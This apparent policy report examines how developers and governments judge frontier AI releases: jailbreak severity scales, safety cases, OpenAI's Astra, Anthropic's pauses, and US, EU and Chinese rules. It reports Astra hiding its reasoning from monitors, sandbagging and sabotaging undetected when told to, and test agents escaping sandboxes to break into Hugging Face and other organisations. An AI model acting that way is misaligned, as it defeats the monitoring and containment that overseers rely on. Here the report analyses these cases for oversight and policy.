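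It is also unclear whether the baseline should include other companies' jailbroken models. FAR.AI estimated the cost of a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 at $58. If raters treat what a jailbroken Grok 4.5 can do as widely available, a jailbreak of another company's model will look less serious. If they don't, they will exaggerate what an attacker gains from that jailbreak. Including jailbroken models seems more accurate to me, but it lets companies benefit from a competitor's weak safeguards.

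FAR.AI launched its leaderboard alongside a different kind of measure, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which consists entirely of defences that competing developers already use. Whether a model has these defences doesn't depend on what rival models can do.

Small gains can also add up, as Wallace and colleagues warned about open-weight models. Suppose each of ten releases lets attackers do 10% more than the release before. Raters who compare each release with the tools of its day will find ten small gains, but attackers will end up able to do about 2.6 times as much as at the start ($1.1^{10} \approx 2.6$). One remedy would be to score each jailbreak twice, once against current tools to decide how urgently to respond and once against the tools of a fixed date to track the trend. Anthropic's draft uses only current tools, though its provision for linked jailbreaks covers a related case,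 in which several narrow jailbreaks each unlock one step of an attack and together unlock all of it.

### Lessons from scoring software flaws

Anthropic modelled its proposal on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which has rated software flaws from 0 to 10 for nearly two decades. The two systems treat time differently. Log4Shell still has the maximum CVSS base score of 10, although every scanner now detects it. CVSS rates the flaw, while the CJS scale rates how much a jailbreak helps someone find or exploit such flaws.

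Resilient Cyber supports having a common scale but warns against relying on the score. CVSS scores don't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected machine is exposed to the internet. The newsletter cites research that found choosing what to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, has since stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS and now uses a decision framework that considers more of the circumstances. Security teams also use EPSS, which estimates the chance that someone will exploit a given flaw within 30 days.

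The CJS axes for ease and discoverability help estimate that chance, but the scale doesn't account for where the model is used. The same jailbreak does far more damage to a company whose model can change its production systems than to one whose model answers customers' questions. Resilient Cyber predicts that organisations will have to adjust scores for this themselves and that most won't, as happened with CVSS.

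Several rival schemes use different criteria. CNAS would grade jailbreaks on universality, how dangerous the unlocked content is, how many people can obtain the technique, and depth, meaning whether the jailbreak works for a single exchange, a longer conversation or a long task that the model carries out as an agent. Adding depth is useful for hacking, where an answer to one question is far from a complete attack. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives a higher score to a jailbreak that works on more models from more companies. Anthropic's raters might see low capability gain when other models give the same answer, so the two schemes could rank the same jailbreak quite differently. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, is developing a broader system that also covers problems such as poisoned training data. Resilient Cyber's author, who helped found that project, thinks it would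 be the most natural place for a jailbreak scale.

In November, the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own scale. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026), it grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria are close to Anthropic's, and raters would still have to compare the jailbroken model with other tools. An industry body is less likely than a single developer to favour one model, but its members make the models that the scale would rate.

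## How developers decide whether to release a model

Developers use their published safety frameworks to decide whether to release a model. Under most of these frameworks, if a model reaches a capability threshold, the company must have stronger safeguards in place, and it releases the model only if it finds the remaining risk acceptable. Severity scales help developers respond to jailbreaks after release.

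*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by one of the people who developed this idea with METR in 2023, explains the original aim. If a company had said publicly that a model was unsafe to train without certain protections, it would have a strong reason to build them quickly.

### What the three frameworks require

The table compares Anthropic's July 2026 policy with those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Google DeepMind column follows the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. The OpenAI column combines the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* with how the company applied it in September 2026.

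| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets the threshold | Help with known or novel chemical and biological weapons; opportunity for sabotage; automated research | "High" and "Critical" levels in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | "Critical capability levels" in weapons, hacking, manipulation, AI research and misalignment |
| What counts as adequate | Minimum protections for known weapons; above that, mostly a strong argument that the risk is low | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | An adequate safety case for each level the model has reached |
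| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, and sometimes also the board and the Trust | Company leaders, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | A corporate governance body |

OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's cybersecurity thresholds measure different things. OpenAI's Critical level measures what a model can do without a person's help. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two tests for this level, and a model needs to pass only one. The first is whether it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them. The second is whether it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. Google DeepMind's level measures uplift, which is how much the model adds to the harm attackers could already do. In principle, the release of a good rival tool could therefore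 take a model back below Google's threshold, but not below OpenAI's.

Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking, even though hacking was the subject of the June dispute. Its system cards describe two tiers of cyber risk, but these are not policy thresholds. The policy's threshold for known weapons is significant help to people with, say, an undergraduate science degree. For novel weapons, the model would have to replace one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit.

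A model meets Anthropic's research threshold if it could replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the speed would fit two years of progress into one, for a gain of 81-fold (9 × 9) rather than 18-fold.

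For known weapons, Anthropic promises classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, along with access controls, jailbreak bounties and protection against theft of the model's weights. It has stopped listing required controls for future levels of capability because it found such lists too rigid. It now asks for a convincing argument instead, and acknowledges that companies may disagree about what makes an argument good.

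Anthropic also recommends stricter standards for the industry than it promises to meet alone. For novel weapons, it thinks developers should be able to withstand even well-funded attackers, which would probably require about the fourth of the five security levels defined by the think tank RAND. Anthropic itself plans to extend its existing protections to more uses. Until February 2026, it had promised to keep the absolute risk from its models acceptable whatever its rivals did. It now argues that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace of development. If a model crosses the research threshold and Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it still commits to delaying the model until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained.

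OpenAI's April 2025 framework let the company adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The standard for adequate safeguards can therefore depend on what other companies do as well as on the model's capability.

### From "the model cannot" to "the safeguards hold"

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and railways. For a weak AI model, the case can be little more than test results showing that the model can't do anything very dangerous. For a stronger one, the developer has to argue that the safeguards will work.

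Let $b$ be the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards, and $u$ the chance that someone who has got past them then causes serious harm with the model's help. A developer that will accept a risk of at most $r$ per attacker needs

$$b \times u \le r$$

As an invented example, suppose $r$ is 1 in 10,000. If $u$ is 1 in 1,000, the safeguards can fail against up to 10% of attackers. If a stronger model raises $u$ to 1 in 2, they can fail against only 0.02%. Safeguards that were good enough for the first model could be far too weak for the second, even if nobody had found a new way past them. Anthropic and OpenAI use words rather than numbers to describe the risk they will accept, so outsiders can't do this calculation for a real release.

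A finding that a model lacks an ability usually stays true of those weights unless better elicitation or further training brings the ability out, but a finding that its safeguards hold can become false as soon as someone publishes a jailbreak. A case for release that relies on safeguards therefore has to cover how quickly the developer would notice and repair a failure.

Anthropic has been making this change in its assessment of sabotage, the danger that its own models might secretly interfere with its work. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". It published a report on the risk of sabotage without waiting for a model to cross the threshold. Under the current policy, a safety case against sabotage can rely heavily on the model's limited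 abilities while the risk is merely plausible. Later cases would probably also need limits on models' access, monitoring of their actions, and evidence that they have no tendency to deceive.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) builds such a case from eight numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm unnoticed. Later claims are about propensity and safeguards. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that a model is severely misaligned in most situations without anyone knowing. If one were, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its precautions would prevent a catastrophe. This part of the case therefore depends mostly on the model's propensities, which are harder to test than its abilities. One limitation the report lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

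### How OpenAI justified releasing a "Critical" model

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level. By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra had reached that level, the first of its models to do so. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later.

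The evidence that Astra could build cyberattacks was strong. It scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of building attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that had become public more recently. While taking that test, Astra discovered two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack. In separate tests run by experts, it built an attack on a hardened browser that could take effect when someone opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of a hardened operating system.

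OpenAI requires safeguards for Critical models during development as well as before release. Under its April 2025 framework, the company had to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified those safeguards. If that rule still applied in August, OpenAI had to write the safeguard standard and meet it within about four weeks.

OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, after AI agents taking the ExploitGym test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI kept some larger training runs for future versions of Astra on hold for longer, and restarted the main one on 28 August, once it had stricter security in place.

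OpenAI had to address two dangers in its case for releasing Astra. The first was that criminals would use the model to attack well-defended systems. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and monitoring provide further protection, and Astra refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk.

The second danger was that Astra would attack something without being asked. OpenAI gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and left tempting routes into the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to use them in 56% of tests with its production safeguards off, while Astra never did. OpenAI also monitors all use of Astra with tools, and the monitor can stop a task partway through. The company warned customers that this would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work with no obvious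 connection to cybersecurity.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed a weak point in the published case on the day of release. Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. OpenAI says that the test conditions were artificial and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than its predecessor.

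Some of the evidence for that reply is hard to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the flags depended on reading the model's reasoning, a model that revealed less of its reasoning could get fewer flags without behaving any better. The ExploitGym result is more convincing because it is based on what the model did, though Astra could have recognised the trap.

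OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". It also restricted access to the ability that led to the rating, at first allowing only a small group of testers to do advanced security work. The published results on the new Chrome flaws came from the configuration for Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for defenders, not from the ordinary product. OpenAI therefore approved a restricted product because of its safeguards, after finding the underlying model dangerous.

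The September results don't cover GPT-6.2 Astra, which was released later in the year with the same rating. The UK institute's December test didn't measure how well Astra's safeguards work, because they were turned off.

### Selling one model to different customers

Anthropic makes the equivalent distinction by customer. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 cost the same, but only organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2. Access is still wider than it was for Mythos 5 at its launch in June.

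The company had described this approach by October 2024. It planned to vet each partner for trustworthiness and for how beneficial its intended use was, and to let this vetting replace some of the usual safeguards. Its policy at the time required products for the general public to withstand intensive attempts to break their safeguards, but accepted a combination of access controls and monitoring for trusted users.

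Vetting can reduce risk even when it is imperfect, mainly because it keeps the number of users small. Suppose 10 million people use the public product, 1 in 1,000 is malicious, and 1% of the malicious users get past the classifiers. That makes 100 successful attackers. If 1,000 approved customers use a version without classifiers, and vetting is so poor that 1 in 1,000 of them is also malicious, there is one successful attacker. These figures are invented, and they leave out criminals who break into approved customers' accounts. The advantage also shrinks as Anthropic approves more customers, so each expansion of access is in effect another release decision.

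### What Anthropic held back in November 2026

On 30 November, three weeks after the launch of Fable 5.2, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" and delayed some launches. Anthropic had found that its misuse classifiers did not yet meet the standard it thought more capable models required. Amodei writes that developers' choices about safeguards and testing determine whether people can misuse a model for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

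The essay also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks. This delay concerned a model that did not exist yet, but some reports confused it with Anthropic's decision to pause the release of an existing model. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes the passage about the classifiers correctly, but presents the six weeks as time to strengthen the existing model's safeguards. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) reports the two decisions separately.

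| What Anthropic held back | Why | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | The misuse classifiers were not good enough | Until they improve |
| Full use of one frontier model by its own staff | To continue testing and strengthen monitoring and controls | While that work continued |
| Pretraining of the next model | To improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment | At least six weeks, from November to January |
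| Use of each new frontier model in research on improving later ones | To take a first step towards a limit on AI speeding up its own development | 14 days after training, as an experiment |

The pause on releases is a straightforward use of the frameworks' basic rule. Anthropic judged its classifiers inadequate for what the new models could do.

The pretraining delay was a different kind of decision because Anthropic could not test the model before training it and had to act on what it expected the model to be able to do. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January.

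Anthropic's policy explicitly leaves the company free to pause in cases the policy doesn't cover. The company argued in February that it could not promise to act alone, and nine months later it acted alone to a limited extent. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He still considers a complete halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable.

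In August, the two companies' positions had been roughly reversed. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI was pausing some work on models, days after Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down. Each company wrote its own rules and decided for itself when they called for a pause.

Some readers doubted that the pretraining delay was a real sacrifice. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next weeks on later training stages anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose the pause if it were fake, given such a public statement. Investors didn't seem worried about the cost. Anthropic's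 shares rose 15.9% that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), though a single day's price change can have many causes.

### Companies that set and revise their own thresholds

Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. It revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons on 26 May, two weeks before it launched Mythos 5. The company said the new wording better matched the danger. A threshold constrains a company less if the company can rewrite it shortly before a launch, though the timing doesn't show that this change made the release easier.

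In an earlier case, which was clearer but minor, Anthropic finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline in its first policy. The next version of the policy lengthened the interval to six months. Anthropic disclosed the lapse itself, judged it harmless and argued that a longer interval would prevent rushed tests. That argument is plausible, but the company was judging its own breach and then changing the rule it had broken.

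GovAI considers Anthropic's Risk Reports and published safety goals valuable, but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. It also worries that other companies will use Anthropic's February rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, it would rather a company be honest about its constraints than retain commitments it would not follow.

The safety goals have the same problem. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met one of them in October, nearly three months early. The goal was an internal method for finding chemical and biological weapons jailbreaks that did at least as well as everyone in its bounty programme combined. Anthropic set the goal, designed the comparison and declared the goal met. A few weeks later, it disclosed that its misuse classifiers were not good enough for its next models. Both findings can be true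 because a better method of attack can reveal weaknesses that the old one missed.

### What embedded evaluators can see and publish

The companies have responded to this criticism mainly by giving outsiders access. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR would have access similar to employees', and compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators would have less access and more limited publishing rights. By the end of November, CyberScoop was listing SecureBio and Accenture alongside METR as embedded evaluators.

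In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. METR also said that Anthropic's August Risk Report had understated this acceleration.

On 10 November, Anthropic stated in its IPO filing that it had met its threshold for automated research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, says the model had probably not met it. Both statements can be true, because the filing was about the company's overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. METR's report may have influenced Anthropic's decision to declare the threshold met, but an earlier version of the filing had already said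 that the company might "imminently" meet it.

The determination may have had less effect than it seems. Anthropic promises a full external review when a Risk Report covers a model that crosses this threshold and the public version leaves out important information. That promise might not apply yet if the company has crossed the threshold but none of its models has.

Outsiders also can't check much of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic argued that publishing it could help other developers speed up. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean the public has to trust both METR and Anthropic.

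The planned external reviews of Risk Reports deal with part of this problem. Reviewers must not reveal confidential details such as a model's architecture, cost or size, but they must comment on whether the redactions are justified and whether they hide anything important to the reviewers' disagreements with Anthropic. Readers would then at least learn from someone outside the company whether the missing evidence matters. Anthropic chooses the reviewers, who must have no financial interest in the company, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them.

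In November, OpenAI made its own arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company said that each organisation would work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but that OpenAI could redact confidential information and ask for delays. A delay could matter a great deal for a release decision. OpenAI began selling Astra four weeks after it came to suspect that Astra was Critical, so an evaluator's objection published a month late would have reached the public after the launch.

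Anthropic's policy leaves the final release decision to the company, so a reviewer can't block a release even by publishing a damning assessment. Amodei now wants legislation to require tests by government agencies or organisations they license. He also favours blocking the training or release of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

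## How governments decide whether a model may be sold

A developer can sell a frontier model in the United States or the European Union without a government licence. Officials may test the model before launch if the developer lets them, and in Europe they can have it taken off the market afterwards. But in China, a company must pass a security assessment before it offers a chatbot to the public.

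Governments also assess different things, so the same model could pass under one arrangement in this table and fail under another.

| Arrangement | What officials or auditors examine | What a bad result can lead to |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, June 2026 | Capability, in hacking only | Early government access, if the developer agrees |
| White House accord, September 2026 | A company's own safety controls | Repairs by the company |
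| EU AI Act, enforceable for these models since August 2026 | Residual risk, which the developer judges first | Fines, restrictions, withdrawal or recall |
| Chinese launch assessment | Answers to set questions, including refusals | No public launch |
| Blocks on Grok, January 2026 | Pictures the product had already made | Loss of access for a whole country |

### The American test of hacking ability

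President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on 2 June 2026, a week before Anthropic launched Fable 5. He had postponed a signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's lead in technology, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026).

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may ask whether a model they are still building qualifies. If it does, they may give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

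PBS described this as vetting for up to a month before public release. But a developer that first releases a model only to partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos, would have to show it to officials before that release, which could be long before the public launch.

The classified tests measure capability alone. In the earlier example of 100 planted flaws, the NSA's designation would depend on the 80 the model finds with its safeguards off. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would presumably get the same designation, because they share their weights. The designation would help officials judge what a thief could do with the weights, or decide which hospitals and banks should get early access to prepare. It is much less useful for deciding whether the public product is safe to sell. The order also has no test for biological weapons.

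A high score gives the government no new power over the model. The order rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence or permit for releasing AI models. It also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a participating developer can't use it to insist on an answer within 30 days. The order relies on existing criminal law to deal with people who misuse AI to break into computers, and directs the Attorney General to prioritise those prosecutions.

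Keeping the tests secret makes it harder for developers to train their models on the answers. It also makes the results hard to contest, since the order lets officials share assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the framework voluntary in form but notes how much administrative structure it creates, and describes it as the administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before release.

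The federal government already had a testing centre, CAISI, which the Commerce Department set up as the US AI Safety Institute and renamed in June 2025. It tests American models by agreement with their developers, and Chinese open-weight models without needing permission. It has no power to stop a release. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and the order lists the institute's director among the officials to consult on the framework. But the order gives the decision on the threshold to the NSA, and it doesn't list the Commerce Department among the bodies to consult on that decision.

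### Approving GPT-5.6 customer by customer

Three weeks after the order, the government went beyond it. On 24 June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that officials had asked the company to release its next model, GPT-5.6, to a short list of trusted partners first. The government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period", according to Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*. The request came out of talks with the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology. Stan describes it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

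Officials worried about what the wrong people could do with a sufficiently capable model, so they controlled who had access to it. This doesn't require a finding about the safeguards. As with the list of partners for Mythos 5, the method suits a preview better than a product for the general public, and GPT-5.6 Sol was on the market by July.

The request was voluntary in that no published order required OpenAI to comply. But 12 days earlier, the Commerce Department had imposed export controls on Fable 5, and OpenAI's managers could reasonably have wondered what would happen if they refused. A government that can't require a licence under one law may still get much the same result by asking, if the company knows the government has other powers.

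### The September accord and its auditors

On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI business signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

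- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, during training and after release
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who checks them too
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes what they find

The accord covers more risks than the June order. The controls should deal with biological and chemical threats as well as hacking, and companies should make sure their models don't break into other systems in unintended ways. But the external auditor assesses only the controls, so it could find that a company's monitoring works as designed and still not know whether the model is too dangerous to sell. If the auditor finds a fault, the company is expected to fix it, but the accord has no provision for stopping a release.

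In December, the companies agreed to deadlines, which Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting. The auditors could therefore start work a month before the standards are due. Each company writes its own standards, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

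The accord has no legal force. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. But the signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

### When a government should be able to block a model

American state laws on frontier AI have mostly been about disclosure. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei recalls that Anthropic supported laws in California, New York and Illinois. He wanted developers to disclose their safety procedures, publish their tests and report serious incidents. He thought stricter rules would have been premature in 2023 and 2024, because nobody knew what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, and a badly aimed law could have added paperwork while missing the main risks.

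Amodei now thinks the risks are clear enough for the government to regulate AI models roughly as it regulates aircraft. In his proposal, any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power would go to a qualified outside tester, who would assess four risks: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. If the tests showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the release or reverse it.

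A test for all four risks would have to cover more than capability. Loss of control depends on what a model tends to do as well as what it can do, and whether a risk is unacceptable depends on the safeguards. Amodei's essay doesn't give a number or a detailed standard for "unacceptable", so a lot would depend on how the regulator defined it. He would limit the regulator's power to these four risks and wants protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

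A confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, and that Politico published on 16 October, set a much higher bar for blocking a model. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government would have had to show a court an imminent catastrophic risk, and evaluators would not have needed a licence. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, and Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws because it was "not precise enough".

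These two standards could treat the same model very differently. Suppose a tester concludes that a new model has a 2% chance of helping someone cause a catastrophe in its first year on sale. A regulator following Amodei's essay could block it, because no aviation authority would accept that risk for an aircraft. Under the leaked bill, officials would have to persuade a judge that a 2% chance spread over a year was "imminent", and the developer could reply that nobody had yet found a jailbreak or planned an attack.

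Requiring a court to agree would protect companies from a government that acts on weak evidence or out of hostility. Amazon's report, as Moussouris described it, would have been very unlikely to pass such a test in June. But a catastrophic risk usually becomes imminent only once an attacker has both a capable model and a way past its safeguards. By then a court order might come too late, particularly if the developer has published the weights. Officials would also need evidence about capability, safeguards and attackers at once, and much of it could be secret or held by the developer.

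A compromise would let officials suspend a release for a few weeks on fairly modest evidence, then require them to convince a court to extend the suspension. That would have limited the damage from a mistake in June without making the government wait for a catastrophe. It would still need rules on what officials must disclose to the developer, because otherwise the developer could not answer the case against it.

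In November, Anthropic again moved towards supporting stricter rules. Amodei outlined five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI may speed up its own development, and measures to control the pace of frontier development. The last two would restrict what companies do internally, long before they sell a model.

### How the EU lets developers judge the risk

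The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk". AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) explains that these are currently models trained with more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations, which covered all the frontier models of the time. A common rule of thumb for the amount of training computation is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

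where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about $9 \times 10^{24}$ operations, just under the line. With 20 trillion tokens it would need $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ and fall under the stricter rules. The threshold depends on how much work went into the training, so officials can apply it before anyone tests what the model can do. It is a rough guide to capability and carries no information about safeguards.

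The EU AI Act requires developers of these models to assess and reduce the risks. Most of the detail is in a Code of Practice from July 2025, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. Under the Code's fourth commitment, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, developers set their own criteria for acceptable risk, determine whether the model meets them, and decide whether to go ahead.

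Under the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), the developer defines measurable tiers for each serious risk. The tiers are based on the model's capabilities, and may also use its propensities or an estimate of the risk. At least one tier must be above anything the model has reached. The developer must also allow for error, for example because people may later draw more ability out of the model or find a way around its safeguards. If the remaining risk isn't acceptable, the developer must act, such as by strengthening the safeguards or keeping the model off the market.

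The Code covers capability, safeguards and residual risk, and lets developers add propensity. But two companies could set different risk tiers and reach opposite decisions about equally dangerous models. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's published thresholds for hacking already differ. The Code requires each developer to justify its criteria, and officials can challenge that justification.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to demand documents from AI developers, which it exercises through its AI Office. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, a request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information wanted and the deadline. The AI Office can also test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. It can request access through the developer's programming interface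 or by other technical means, including the source code, and developers that refuse face fines.

The European Commission can then use *Article 93* to request that a developer comply with the general duties, take measures to reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can request measures against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on withdrawal and recall sets no standard of proof beyond the general condition that a request be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission can fine a developer that doesn't comply with a request.

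The maximum fine for breaking the rules on these models is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies to companies with turnover above €500 million. A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million. For a company with €100 million in turnover, the limit is €15 million, or 15% of turnover.

### Agents that escaped from their tests

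The Commission's first big case concerns break-ins by models during testing, which the usual tests of safeguards don't cover. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models had got out of a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic said that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests. By September it had reported four such cases, according to Mascellino, and Meta had also disclosed a testing incident.

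These break-ins did not require a jailbreak or involve a customer seeking a forbidden answer, so refusals and classifiers aimed at customers were irrelevant. Preventing them depended on the test environment containing the model and the model staying within the limits of its task. A weaker model might have had the same tendency to exceed those limits but lacked the skill to break in anywhere, so the harm depended on capability, propensity and containment together.

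Testing capability can itself be dangerous, because testers turn safeguards off. If the test environment isn't fully sealed, people outside it are exposed to a version of the model that the developer would never sell them. An incident during one of the AI Security Institute's own cyber tests suggests that having a government body run the tests doesn't remove this risk.

Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but it considered them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, who runs technology policy at the Commission, said the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered outside evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

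OpenAI and Anthropic have each answered two rounds of questions from the European Commission. In the second, the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, how many had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their risk assessments, according to the Taiwanese news report *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家* (黃, 2026). The Commission received the last answers on 24 November and has refused to publish the number of incidents.

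Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could begin in December 2026 or January 2027, according to a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources and cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies. It has not found that either company broke the law.

The Act may not apply. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, told Euronews that this clearly excludes tests. An unnamed Commission official read the exemption more narrowly, saying the Commission would not enforce the rules at the testing stage but could do so once a model had escaped and affected the EU market, where Hugging Face has customers. Bloomberg's sources suggested a different argument, that the break-ins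 could count as a failure to assess risk properly.

Scannell's reading fits the purpose of the exemption better if the model was never on sale, since a researcher who tests an unfinished model has not yet offered it to anyone. It is less convincing when customers already use the model, because the developer's duty to assess its risks continues after launch. The official's argument is also awkward, because if the law applies only once a model has escaped and harmed someone, the Commission can punish bad containment but can do little to check it in advance. A rule about the safety of test environments would address the danger more directly than a rule about which models may be sold.

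### Refusal rates in China's launch assessment

China checks services before launch, mostly for the content they produce. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, that covers public chatbots. The company assesses the service, or hires someone to do it, and files the results with the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The regulator's officials can also test the service themselves.

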